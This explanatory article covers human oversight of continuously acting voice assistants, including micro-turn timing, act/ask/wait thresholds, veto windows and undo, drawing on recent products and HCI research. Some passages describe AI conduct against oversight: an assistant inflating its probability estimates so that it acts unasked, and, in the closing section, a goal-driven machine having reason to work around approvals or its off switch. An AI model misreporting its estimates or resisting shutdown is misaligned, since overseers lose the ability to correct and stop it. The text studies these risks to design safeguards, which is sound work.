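# Human Oversight of AI Assistants That Act Continuously in Real Time

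## What continuously acting assistants do and why step-by-step review fails

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can see what the system does, correct it and stop it. With chatbots, this has mostly required little extra effort because the program does nothing between its reply and the next message. A continuously acting assistant is an AI system that follows a live task without pausing and may speak or act at any moment, without waiting for a request. It can answer aloud while the person is still talking and at the same time search the web, edit a document or send a message. Researchers call a system mixed-initiative when either the person or the machine may start an action, and with these assistants either may do so many times a minute.

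More than 150 million people a week already use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), though that figure includes people who only dictate text.

### From turns to a continuous stream

Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) describes a turn-based chatbot as taking in nothing until the person finishes typing or speaking, and nothing new while it generates a reply. After the reply, nothing further happens until the person's next message, so they have time to look for mistakes, though they may miss some. Most habits of reviewing AI output depend on this pause.

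Early voice assistants still took turns with the speaker. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models, one to transcribe speech, one to write an answer and one to read it out. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model but still waited for silence, so a short pause or a passing car could count as the end of a turn and cause the model to interrupt. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) of OpenAI explain that a turn detector cuts the speaker off if it triggers too early and makes the assistant sluggish if it triggers too late.

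A full-duplex system can receive input and produce output at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares it to a telephone call and a turn-based system to a walkie-talkie. Research models have worked this way since at least 2024, when the laboratory Kyutai released Moshi. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that Moshi responds after about 200 milliseconds in practice.

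Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published a research preview of its own full-duplex system in May 2026 and called it an interaction model. The system divides time into 200-millisecond micro-turns, and the model takes in input and produces output during each one. In an invented example, a person busy with a report says, "Send Dana the draft, no, the summary." The one second that begins at the words "the draft" spans five micro-turns.

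- **0 to 400 milliseconds.** Two micro-turns bring in "the draft", along with whatever the camera and the text channel carry. The model's output is silence.
- **400 to 600 milliseconds.** The model starts a tool call to fetch the file and attach it to an email. In the same slice it begins to say "Sure".
- **600 to 800 milliseconds.** The word "no" comes in while "Sure" is still sounding and the tool call is still running.
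- **800 to 1,000 milliseconds.** "The sum–" comes in. The model stops talking. Whether the tool call stops as well depends on how the engineers built it.

Work that takes longer than a moment goes to a slower, stronger background model that shares the context of the conversation. When the results are ready, the live model includes them in what it is saying. The work is divided this way because the live model has to be fast. The preview model has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time, and Thinking Machines Lab found its larger models too slow to serve in this setting. The engineer Sean Goedecke says a model fast enough for 200-millisecond turns "cannot be particularly intelligent". Much of the work therefore happens in a model that the person doesn't hear and can't argue with directly.

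### GPT-Live

OpenAI released GPT-Live on 8 July 2026 with the same division of labour. The live model's output determines, many times a second, whether the assistant speaks, keeps listening, pauses, interrupts or calls a tool. The background model at launch was GPT-5.5. Developers can now pair GPT-Live with GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The Chinese news report *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (凤凰网, 2026) says that an updated version has run in ChatGPT since 15 October and became available to developers on 20 November.

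The delegated work travels on a separate path from the audio. Uberti and Malkani write that a slow tool call can delay its own result but cannot hold up the conversation. This makes the conversation pleasant, but it also means that nobody can tell from a smooth conversation how the delegated work is going.

That work is increasing. *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks* (Rao, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's announcement, that on 23 July the company added GPT-Live to its desktop app, where people can control the computer and direct several agents by voice. In OpenAI's example, described in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026), the assistant helps with a work trip: it checks the calendar for conflicts, searches the inbox for flight changes and prepares meeting notes while the user makes coffee. Nobody reviews those steps as they happen,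 and not having to review them is a large part of the appeal.

Software does some of the reviewing instead. OpenAI's safety document for the launch, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), describes automatic checks that run on both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. When they detect potentially unsafe content, they can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. These checks don't need three seconds to react, but they look only for unsafe content. They would miss a mistake like sending Dana a draft instead of a summary, because the content of the draft is safe.

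The lack of turns also causes a problem for automated checks. Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still expect discrete messages, so a server has to reconstruct them from overlapping speech. Uberti and Malkani explain that the server uses partial transcripts and timing signals to infer who has the floor. It treats the newest message as provisional because the wording, timing and even the speaker may change as more sound arrives, and it finalises the message only when somebody has held the floor for long enough. Although automated checks are faster than a human reviewer, they must still either read the provisional record and risk acting on words nobody said, or wait for the final record and act late.

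A related product, the always-on agent, works through a person's email, calendar and other accounts in the background while the person does something else. Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Overhearing LLM Agents*, sort assistants that listen in on human activity by when they become active, whether they only read information or also change things, and whether they work in real time or afterwards. An always-on agent may change things, but it can usually leave a doubtful action in a queue until evening and lose only some hours, whereas an assistant in a live task would miss the task if it waited that long. However, the live assistant has a person within earshot, while the background agent's mistakes go unseen until somebody checks. Some products combine the two. OpenAI describes Voice as a live interface to Work, its agent for long, multi-step jobs, and a job still running when the call ends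 can continue. In both settings the person answers for the result, because websites may treat an agent's approved clicks and signed-in actions as the account holder's own, as OpenAI warns developers.

### A time budget

A rough calculation, using illustrative numbers and an assumed human reaction time, shows why nobody can approve a live assistant's every step. If the assistant takes five micro-turns a second and a person needs three seconds to notice an error and stop it, the person is 15 micro-turns late. If the person spent three seconds approving each micro-turn in advance, a ten-minute task of 3,000 micro-turns would take two and a half hours.

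Most micro-turns are silence or "mm-hm" and contain nothing to approve. The few that matter set off an action. A person can intervene in time if *L*, the time they need to notice and stop the action, is less than *W*, the time between the first perceptible sign of the action and the moment when nobody can reverse it. *W* may be a fraction of a second for an email and months for an edit to a document with a version history.

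Present systems are also slower than their micro-turns suggest. In one benchmark that Xu and colleagues cite, voice systems took about four to ten seconds to handle spoken requests that needed tools. Someone who needs three seconds to react could catch some of those errors if a sound or visual cue marked the start. But engineers are working to shorten the delay. Another system in the survey predicts the end of a speaker's turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead and starts computing based on that prediction, which cuts the average response time by about half a second. This is harmless as long as the early work can be undone, but if it can't be, the action can begin before the person has finished asking for it.

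### The four parts of effective control

When a person can't approve every step, they still have effective control of an assistant if they can notice a wrong action, judge it, intervene in time and restore what it changed. These abilities depend on one another, so a stop button doesn't help someone who never learns that the assistant sent an email.

*Noticing* requires a sign that reaches the person, and the timing of the assistant's own remarks matters most here. An interjection is an unrequested remark or question from the assistant during a live task. "I'm sending Dana the draft" would be a valuable one. Every interjection has an interruption cost, which is the time, errors and strain it causes the person. This tends to be lower at a breakpoint, a moment between two parts of a task. An assistant that announces everything immediately wears the person down, but one that waits for the next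 breakpoint may speak after *W* has run out. Staying silent also causes problems, because people who merely watch automation lose awareness and skill, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem.

To judge an action, a person needs information as well as time. A message that reads only "Sent" does not tell them which file was sent. Deference, the assistant's yielding to the person, helps most with judging when it takes the form of approval, in which the person consents before the assistant acts. The action then waits for as long as the person needs to think. However, attention declines over many requests (approval fatigue), and somebody has to be looking. On the web and on phones, ChatGPT Voice shows such requests on the screen and does not accept a spoken yes, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*. The user of an otherwise hands-free assistant therefore has to look at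 the screen and respond by hand for a few seconds.

*Intervening* depends on other forms of deference: giving way when spoken over and obeying a stop. A designer can also have the assistant announce an action and leave a veto window, a limited time in which the person can cancel the action before it runs automatically. A veto window deliberately fixes *W* in the time budget. Spoken intervention can fail because, as Xu and colleagues stress, stopping speech and cancelling a prepared action are separate control decisions. The assistant in the example fell silent at "no", which sounds like obedience to the person, but the draft may still go out. Keeping the assistant silent is also unreliable. OpenAI tells users they can ask it to wait until they want a response, but warns that long pauses or background speech may still trigger it.

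*Restoring* makes the other parts less demanding. Undo means restoring the state that held before an action, and where it works, a mistake stays small even if the person notices it an hour later. Where the old state cannot be restored, there may be a compensating action that offsets the first, such as a refund or a correction. Dana can receive the summary with an apology, but Dana has already read the draft. Undo also doesn't help the person notice a mistake, so they need a trustworthy record of what happened. Voice transcripts are a poor record because, as OpenAI cautions, they may not match what either side said, especially where speech overlaps, which is often where people make spoken corrections.

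### More room to steer, or less time to review

Thinking Machines Lab draws a hopeful conclusion from the same design. It argues that in most real work, people cannot state their requirements in full and walk away, but find out what they want by clarifying and objecting along the way. It says a turn-based model limits how much of their knowledge and judgement reaches the model and how much of the model's work they can follow, so people drop out of work that still needs them because "the interface has no room for them". Thinking Machines Lab cites Clark and Brennan (1991), who held that people understand each other better when they share a view of the matter, receive information as the other produces it, and can send and receive at once. It also cites another developer's report on a frontier model, which found the benefits less clear when users worked with the model hands-on than when it ran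 by itself for long stretches. Thinking Machines Lab takes this as a sign that developers have optimised for the person's absence.

The argument is stronger for long tasks than for short ones. If an agent misunderstands its instructions in the first minute and reports back in the fortieth, it wastes the time in between, which a person could have prevented by saying "not that folder" in minute two. In the short request about Dana, the live design that let the user interrupt also made the interruption necessary. A turn-based assistant would have handled that request better because it would have waited for the end of the sentence and received the correction along with the instruction, unless its turn detector had wrongly treated the comma as the end of the request.

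A wider channel also doesn't guarantee that people can steer through it. Thinking Machines Lab argues for live steering but still treats it as an open research problem. Its *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), published eight days after the launch, offered grants of $100,000 each for work on problems that included how people can get real-time updates on what an agent is doing and steer it live.

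The opposing worry is that an assistant will act before anyone can review the action. The survey by Xu and colleagues makes this precise by defining a commitment boundary, the point at which a provisional interpretation of speech becomes stored state, a plan or a request that the system may execute. Before the boundary, a correction replaces the old interpretation. After it, other components may already depend on that interpretation, so the system must cancel, replan or recover. Full-duplex systems can cross the boundary while the speaker is still revising what they said. The survey finds that, across the literature, engineers are integrating speech, memory and tools faster than they are learning to observe what the combined system does.

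Xu and colleagues also separate the moment when speech ends from the moment when the system commits, which settles much of the dispute. Full-duplex design doesn't require the two to coincide. A system can listen in slices of 200 milliseconds and prepare an email based on a guess, but hold it back until it has resolved an ambiguity or obtained permission. Thinking Machines Lab counts the person's chances to speak up, while the worry is about how long an action can still be revised. An assistant that listened in short slices but waited before committing would do well on both measures. It would also feel slower, which gives companies a reason to build something else.

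### What the companies' safety tests measure

The published safety tests do not show which kind of assistant the companies have built. Thinking Machines Lab's safety work concerns refusals and robustness over long conversations, and the company reports a refusal rate on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. OpenAI's tests are more extensive but have a similar focus. One set uses recordings that users agreed to share, chosen because older voice models had handled them badly, and another uses synthetic speech that targets edge cases in OpenAI's policies. For the recordings, OpenAI transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response for safety. The new models mostly matched or beat their predecessors. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 97 percent on illicit behaviour, against 74 percent for Advanced Voice Mode. On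 emotional reliance the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but the difference was not statistically significant. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, tried child-like voices, impersonation, scams and distorted audio. A further review concluded that neither voice model, working without delegation, could plausibly count as high-risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

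None of this measures whether the assistant interjects at the wrong time or takes a wrong action. A response with flawless content gets the same grade whether it interrupts the person mid-sentence or waits for them to finish.

Both companies test timing, but as a capability. Thinking Machines Lab has benchmarks called TimeSpeak and CueSpeak that test when its model speaks, and OpenAI reports results on turn-taking, interruptions and tool calls made when speakers correct themselves. These scores help developers choose a model, but an email to the wrong person doesn't lower them more than a failed restaurant search does. The system card does not include these scores.

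The card discusses tools in only one place. It describes the voice models' own cybersecurity risk as highly constrained at launch, because they could not execute code and had no broad access to tools apart from the models they delegate to. OpenAI promises there to reassess the risk before enabling more tools. Fifteen days later, people could control their computers by voice. This is probably consistent with the card, since agents such as Codex carry out the actions and have their own safeguards. OpenAI also ran its content tests with delegation switched on. But no published safety test covers the handoff of an instruction from one model to the other, so a voice model that misses the word "no" and an agent that then sends the draft as instructed would each pass.

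## Theory: when an assistant should act, ask or stay silent

Testing whether an assistant spoke or acted at the wrong moment requires a standard for the right moment. Researchers in human-computer interaction began to develop such a standard in the late 1990s, after a dispute about whether software should take the initiative at all.

### Control or delegation

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, took opposite sides of that dispute before two conference audiences. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for software in which people point at what they want to change, see the result within a tenth of a second and can reverse every small step. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, arranged by age and by the number of days each had waited for a decision. Some odd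 lines looked like a bug but came from drug raids, after which a group of cases had moved through the system together. People see such a pattern at once, and he doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate it. He was more concerned about responsibility. People who understand and control each step can answer for the result, and he thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermined this.

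Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory defended software agents, programs that learn a person's habits, take the initiative and keep running while the person does something else. By 1997 computers gave access to a constantly changing web and most of their users had no training, whereas twenty years earlier a computer had held only what its user put there. Maes argued that people have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point. One of the laboratory's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. The owner of a U2 album could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months. Maes was happy to give up control of such details, just as she would not have repaired a car engine herself, even with a perfect interface for doing so.

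In their debate over direct manipulation and interface agents, Shneiderman and Maes agreed on several points. Maes called the two approaches complementary and wanted people to be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts itself out of sight, as a car engine does, as long as its visible behaviour stays predictable. They differed most on errors. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes answered that her laboratory worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending a web page that nobody wants, because agents that are always right would be very hard to build. Shneiderman answered that in an emergency people switch off automation they can't predict and do only what they have rehearsed. Neither offered a way to work out how much initiative an agent should take given the harm its errors could do.

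### Horvitz's principles and LookOut

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research listed twelve principles for combining direct manipulation with automation. They fall into five groups according to the design question each helps answer.

| Question | Principles |
|---|---|
| Is automation worth having here? | (1) Offer real value over doing the task by hand |
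| What does the person want? | (2) Allow for uncertainty about their goals; (11) remember recent interactions; (12) keep learning by observation |
| Should the system act, ask or do less? | (4) Weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties; (5) ask in order to resolve key uncertainties; (8) do something less precise when unsure |
| When and in what manner? | (3) Consider the person's attention; (10) behave in socially appropriate ways |
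| What if the guess is wrong? | (6) Make it easy to start and stop the service; (7) keep poor guesses cheap; (9) let the person refine the result |

Mutlu, who teaches Horvitz's principles at the University of Wisconsin, turns them into four yes-or-no questions. If all four answers are yes, the system should act. Otherwise, it should ask or wait. A designer can apply this checklist quickly, but unlike Horvitz's own method, it doesn't let the system act on a doubtful guess when a mistake would do very little harm.

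Horvitz tried the method in LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. When someone opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low and asked if it was medium. If the probability was high, it looked for a date and time in the message and filled in an appointment. If it could not identify a day, it showed the whole week. In its hands-free mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If nobody answered, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer when the probability was higher or when the person said "hmmm".

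LookOut also modeled how long to wait before offering help. Horvitz recorded how long people took between opening a message and calling up the calendar themselves. This pause increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly for short messages, then steeply, and finally levels off. LookOut waited as long as the curve predicted before offering help. It could also fit a curve to one person's habits, or the person could set a fixed delay.

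The most LookOut did on its own was display a tentative appointment, which the person still had to save. In an assistant that sends email, that would count as a suggestion. Like Maes, Horvitz therefore tested the method on tasks where errors have minor consequences, although the mathematics also covers errors with serious ones.

### Deriving the thresholds

Suppose an assistant could do one thing for a person, such as emailing Dana the summary. Let *p* be the probability that the person wants this, *B* the gain from acting if they do, and *L* the loss from acting if they don't. (*L* was a reaction time in the time budget above, but from here on it is this loss.) Staying silent has a value of zero. Acting has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, so it is better than silence when *p* is above *L*/(*L* + *B*).

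Horvitz starts from four utilities, one for each combination of whether the assistant acts and whether the person has the goal. *B* is the difference in utility that acting makes when the person has the goal, so it includes the harm of leaving them without help. *L* is the difference acting makes when they don't have the goal.

The assistant can also ask, which places a burden of *q* on the person in time and distraction. If the person answers correctly and the assistant does what they say, they get the gain whenever they want the action and never suffer the loss. Asking is then worth *pB* − *q*, so it beats silence when *p* is above *q*/*B*. Acting beats asking when the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*, is smaller than *q*, which happens when *p* is above 1 − *q*/*L*.

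Suppose a wanted email saves the person 4 minutes, an unwanted one takes them 16 minutes to put right and a question takes them 1 minute. The assistant should then stay silent when the probability that the email is wanted is below 0.25, ask from 0.25 and act from 0.94. If it couldn't ask, it should act from 0.8, so the option of a quick question makes it act without permission much less often.

| Situation | *B* | *L* | *q* | Ask from | Act from |
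|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moment | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Bad moment | 4 | 16 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Easily reversed action | 4 | 1 | 1 | never | 0.20 |

The second row describes a person in the middle of a difficult paragraph, who loses 3 minutes to a question. The assistant now stays silent up to a probability of 0.75 and acts without asking from 0.81. At a *q* of 3.2, the range for asking disappears. At a probability of 0.9, this assistant would ask a relaxed person before acting but would go ahead without asking if the person were busy. Making questions more disruptive therefore favours acting unasked as well as staying silent.

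That result holds only if the action itself goes unnoticed. Horvitz assumed that an unwanted action does more harm the harder a person is concentrating on something else, since LookOut's windows could cover their work. If *L* rises from 16 to 48 when *q* triples, the threshold for acting returns to 0.94. An email sent by a background model covers nothing on the screen, so a designer who counts only the disturbance will leave *L* at 16. But *L* should still rise, because a busy person is less likely to catch the mistake in time. If the assistant announces the action and the announcement interrupts as much as a question would, acting is never better than asking.

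In the third row, the person can reverse the action with 1 minute of effort. Asking is never the best option because answering a question takes as much effort as reversing a mistake, so the assistant acts once the probability that the person wants the action reaches 0.2. At that threshold, four out of five actions are unwanted. Undo can lower *L* this far only if the person notices the error.

Asking can be worse than the formula implies, depending on how the person has to answer. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman argued that speaking a command takes up working memory that people need for solving problems, whereas pointing leaves it free. If so, a question that needs a spoken answer is most disruptive during work that is least suited to interruption. Approval fatigue can also make asking worse. If the person carelessly approves half of the unwanted actions, the threshold above which asking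 beats silence rises from 0.25 to 0.75 in the ordinary case.

### From one decision to a stream

LookOut made its decision once per message, while an assistant with 200-millisecond micro-turns can make it 18,000 times an hour. A false start occurs when the assistant speaks or acts although the person wanted nothing. If 0.1 percent of micro-turns contain a false start, the person gets 18 an hour, or one every 200 seconds.

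Whether the person can rely on the assistant depends on what share of its interventions they want. Suppose that ten moments in the hour call for help and the assistant catches them all. With the 18 false starts, it intervenes 28 times, and the person wanted 36 percent of those interventions. To meet the threshold of 0.94 from the ordinary case, the assistant could make at most about one false start in 27,000 micro-turns.

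The calculation treats micro-turns as independent. In practice, neighbouring micro-turns contain almost the same evidence, so errors cluster, and the person may experience a run of them as a single false start. Requiring two positive micro-turns in a row would cut 18 false starts an hour to about one every 55 hours if errors were independent, but it helps less in practice because whatever misled the model in one micro-turn is usually still present in the next.

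Horvitz and others have since measured how accuracy per decision differs from accuracy per task. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people who carried out physical tasks, such as binding a notebook, with instructions from a headset. The original assistant had waited for people to say that they were ready. The researchers replayed 1,179 steps and asked AI models once a second whether the person had finished, to see when a proactive assistant would have moved on. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 76 to 83 percent of these queries correctly. Yet they would have moved on too early in 20 to 48 percent of the steps, because a single wrong "yes" triggers the next instruction. Gemini-3.1-Pro with video had the highest accuracy per query, but also the highest share of premature instructions among the setups queried every second.

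Newer models have replaced these, and nobody in the study received a premature instruction, so the study could not measure how much harm one does. The same arithmetic applies to better models, though, so a developer who reports only accuracy per decision leaves out how often the assistant will bother someone. Andrist and colleagues found that waiting for two or three consecutive "yes" answers can reduce premature instructions, but sometimes the assistant then saves less time.

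### Waiting as an option with its own value

The thresholds treat acting, asking and staying silent as a one-time choice. But an assistant that acts continuously can stay silent and choose again a moment later, often with better evidence. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, accounts for this by defining the value of silence as whatever the assistant can gain by observing further and then making the best available choice. The assistant should intervene only when the best permitted intervention is worth more than silence, whose value is usually above zero.

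In the email to Dana, suppose that *B* is 4, *L* is 16 and *q* is 1, as in the ordinary case, and that the assistant estimates a 0.95 probability that the person wants to send the draft. The simple rule favours acting, which is worth 3.0, over asking, which is worth 2.8. Now suppose that by waiting half a second the assistant would hear the rest of the sentence and know for certain, and that the delay reduces the value by 0.1. Waiting is then worth 3.7, because the assistant gets its answer without having to ask. It should wait whenever the delay reduces the value by less than both *q* and the expected loss from acting, which is 0.8 here.

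Waiting has no such value if the evidence won't improve or if the chance to help will pass. A warning about a hot pan can't wait for the end of a sentence. The calculation also depends on how heavily the designer weights the future. Tang and colleagues use a discount factor, a number below one by which the value of an outcome shrinks with each step into the future, and they caution that its meaning depends on how long a step lasts. At a factor of 0.99, an outcome a minute away keeps 55 percent of its weight if steps last one second, but only 5 percent if they are micro-turns of 200 milliseconds. A designer who carried the setting over from a slower system would unintentionally make the assistant give less weight to later outcomes.

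Horvitz's thresholds are a special case of this framework, with one decision and a fixed list of options whose value changes linearly with *p*. Outside that case, a threshold on the probability of need alone is not generally the best rule, since two actions with the same *p* may differ greatly in quality and risk. Tang and colleagues also distinguish acting from assisting, which means offering information or a draft that the person can reject. LookOut's tentative appointments would count as assistance. A question is useful as a source of information only if some possible answer would change what the assistant does next.

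An assistant can choose how long to wait based on its own uncertainty. In one of the methods that Andrist and colleagues tested, the model estimated how many more seconds the person needed and looked again only after that time. With Gemini-3.1-Pro, this cut premature instructions to 11 percent of steps and still captured 32 percent of the possible time savings. With GPT-5.1, the same method produced premature instructions in 49 percent of steps, so the benefit of waiting depends on how good the model's estimates are.

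*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses uncertainty to decide when to reason for longer. The system estimates the probability that the person needs help and the probability that they would accept it. It offers help when the probability of acceptance is at least *C*<sub>FA</sub>/(*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *p*<sub>need</sub>*C*<sub>FN</sub>), where *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the penalty for a false alarm, *C*<sub>FN</sub> the penalty for missed help and *p*<sub>need</sub> the probability of need. When the need is certain, this threshold is the same as *L*/(*L* + *B*), with *C*<sub>FA</sub> as *L* and *C*<sub>FN</sub> as *B*. If *C*<sub>FA</sub> is 16 and *C*<sub>FN</sub> is 4, the threshold is 0.80 when the need is certain and 0.89 when *p*<sub>need</sub> is 0.5. The system runs a slower round of reasoning when the probability of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, where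 a small error could reverse the decision.

About 11 percent of cases went through the slower round. On 233 clips of coding, writing and daily activities, 23 percent of PRISM's offers were unwanted, against 50 percent for an earlier system built for the same purpose and 28 percent for PRISM's larger teacher model. Other AI models judged what people would have wanted. When human experts judged instead, PRISM's figure was 26 percent. The system puts no explicit value on waiting, and it assumes that each type of error always does the same amount of harm. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that missed help does more harm near a deadline and that a false alarm does less when someone is visibly stuck.

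This is part of a wider pattern. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of timing in always-on assistants, describes two bodies of research that hardly cite each other. Work from 1999 to 2017 modelled the downsides of interruption rigorously, but researchers had no assistant that could do much. Work since 2024 uses capable assistants but considers those downsides only in part. Some papers penalise false alarms, while others count mental load, breaches of social norms or computation, and An finds no work that combines them. An assistant that accounts for only one of these downsides will tend to set *q* too low. It will then ask too often and, by the arithmetic above, act unasked too rarely, which is at least safer than the opposite error.

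### Are the numbers good enough?

The rule depends on estimates of loss that are largely guesses. Nobody knows, for example, that a wrong email wastes 16 minutes of a particular person's time. Halving that guess lowers the threshold for acting to 0.88, and doubling it raises the threshold to 0.97. This seemingly small change is the difference between accepting one unwanted action in 8 and one in 32.

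Horvitz responded by letting people set the values. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad each outcome would be. Someone who sets *q* at 1 minute and lets the assistant act only at a probability of 0.99 or higher is treating a mistake as 100 times as bad as a question. Being able to make these choices gives people real control over when the assistant takes the initiative, provided they can set different values for drafting and for sending.

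How disruptive an interruption is also changes from minute to minute. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, programmers engaged with 52 percent of suggestions at workflow boundaries but dismissed 62 percent of those made mid-task. Users won't keep adjusting a slider to match, so Microsoft Research's *BusyBody* project built personalised models that use context, such as the user's computer activity, to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. An is less hopeful that systems can learn this for assistance in general. Mobile health programs can learn when to send a prompt because they randomise the timing and measure the effect on a validated outcome. Open-ended assistance has no such outcome, so developers have no agreed measure of good timing to train on.

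The probabilities may also be wrong. They are calibrated if they match how often the person wants the action, so that the person wants it in 94 percent of the cases to which the assistant assigns 0.94. Fu and colleagues tested a model without their training or calibration. Its score on F1, a measure that combines missed help with false alarms, was 81 with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 70 with the more sophisticated threshold that varies with need, and 47 with one that reflected only the costs. The last two did worse because they relied more heavily on inaccurate probabilities. After training and calibration, the full system scored 87. Developers should therefore check the probabilities before they refine the decision rule.

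An assistant's decisions about when to help are hard to check in real use. If it makes a poor suggestion, the developer can learn from the person's rejection, but if it stays silent, nobody finds out whether help would have been welcome. Tang and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on visible acceptance will come to favour moments when people accept easily, which may not be the moments when they need help.

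Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) point out in *Position* that an assistant can assign well-calibrated probabilities even when its picture of the task is incomplete. Suppose it gives a 0.97 probability that the person wants to send Dana the summary. That estimate may be a sound prediction of the person's wishes but not account for the salary figures on page three, which the person has also forgotten. No threshold on *p* can detect this omission, because the assistant has no variable for what it left out. Kaur and colleagues add that decisive action can change the situation so much that the evidence of the mistake disappears. They would tie the strength of an intervention to how much the assistant can legitimately claim to understand. On unfamiliar tasks, the assistant would then ask or draft even when *p* is high, but this doesn't settle how it would recognise that its picture is incomplete.

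### Who does the calculation?

Even good estimates would leave a problem for oversight, because the assistant computes *p*, and often the costs too, and so determines how often the people overseeing it get asked. In the ordinary case, where the true probability is 0.85, asking is worth 2.4 and acting is worth 1.0. An assistant that reports 0.95 will act, and by its own figures it will have followed the rule correctly. Training that rewards accepted or completed actions can be enough to inflate the estimate, even if the assistant has no bad intentions.

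One reply is to separate the decision to intervene from the model that produces the help. Fu and colleagues keep the rule for intervening outside the trained response policy, so a developer can inspect it and change its penalties without retraining. The developer may not be able to inspect the rule's inputs in the same way, because a model still estimates the probabilities. A developer who logs every estimate can later compare them with what people accepted, corrected or undid, but this comparison leaves out the cases where the assistant stayed silent.

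Tang and colleagues go further and separate permission from the calculation of expected benefit. In their framework, a ledger records what the person has allowed, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change the ledger, and the assistant may not infer permission from the person's behaviour. The framework rules out any unauthorised action, however large its expected benefit, though the assistant may still ask for permission. It also rules out any action whose probability of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit. This safeguard is weaker against an overconfident assistant because the probability comes from the assistant's own beliefs.

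Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, puts a similar limit on assistants that accompany a person all day. Ferreira uses the term "activation problem" for the choice between acting, asking, monitoring, deferring and refraining, and imagines an assistant that notices a critical warning at work, a burst of messages about a school event and a health alert within a few minutes. The warning would ordinarily come first, but the messages would take priority if they reported an injured child. Because an assistant has to make such choices without instructions, Ferreira proposes giving it a standing mandate that the person can revoke, and keeping a record of its decisions to refrain as well as its actions. The record would provide some of the data that is missing when an assistant stays silent. The proposal is theoretical, and Ferreira reports no tests of it.

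Permission and mandates limit what an assistant can do when it miscalculates, but they are too broad to determine the right action. Permission to email Dana allows the assistant to send the draft as well as the summary, so the person depends on the assistant's estimate of *p* or on their own ability to stop the email.

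## Theory and system design: stopping, vetoing and undoing actions

An assistant can let a person intervene before it sends an email, during a short delay, or only afterwards, when it is too late to stop an unwanted one. Engineers described these arrangements long before language models existed.

### Approval, veto and report

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how an operator at the surface and a computer should share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale of automation ranges from a person doing everything to a computer acting without asking or telling anyone. Three levels in the middle matter most for a live assistant.

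| Level | What the computer does | Dana's email | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, approval | Acts only if the person agrees | "Shall I send Dana the summary?" | The email stays |
| 6, veto window | Announces the action and leaves limited time to stop it | "Sending Dana the summary in five seconds." | The email goes |
| 7, report | Acts, then has to tell the person | "I've sent Dana the summary." | The email has gone |

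The main difference is in the last column. A distracted person misses out on some help under approval, but lets unwanted actions through under a veto. A designer who replaces approval with a veto window to reduce approval fatigue therefore also changes the effect of inattention from blocking actions to allowing them.

The scale describes how much authority the computer has, but not what it uses that authority for. Sheridan and two co-authors later separated four kinds of work: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of authority. An assistant might look up Dana's address without telling anyone but still need approval to send.

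A veto works only if the person notices the announcement, then decides and reacts before the window closes. Suppose they notice 70 percent of announcements of unwanted emails and stop 60 percent of the emails they notice in time. The veto then stops 42 percent of unwanted emails (0.7 × 0.6). A longer window can raise only the share of noticed emails that they stop, so even an unlimited window would stop no more than 70 percent of unwanted emails. A louder announcement can raise the share they notice, but it also interrupts them more.

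In the ordinary case from the threshold rule, where a wanted email saves 4 minutes and an unwanted one wastes 16, this veto cuts the average loss from an unwanted email to 9.3 minutes. The assistant could then act when an email is at least 70% likely to be wanted, instead of 80%. This is a modest gain for a safeguard that seems to offer full control. The calculation also assumes that the announcement doesn't disturb anyone and that the delay does no harm.

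### Why a machine might accept being stopped

Approvals and vetoes also depend on the assistant not working around them. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to do so, because it can't reach the goal once somebody switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out when a machine that maximises expected benefit would leave its off switch alone.

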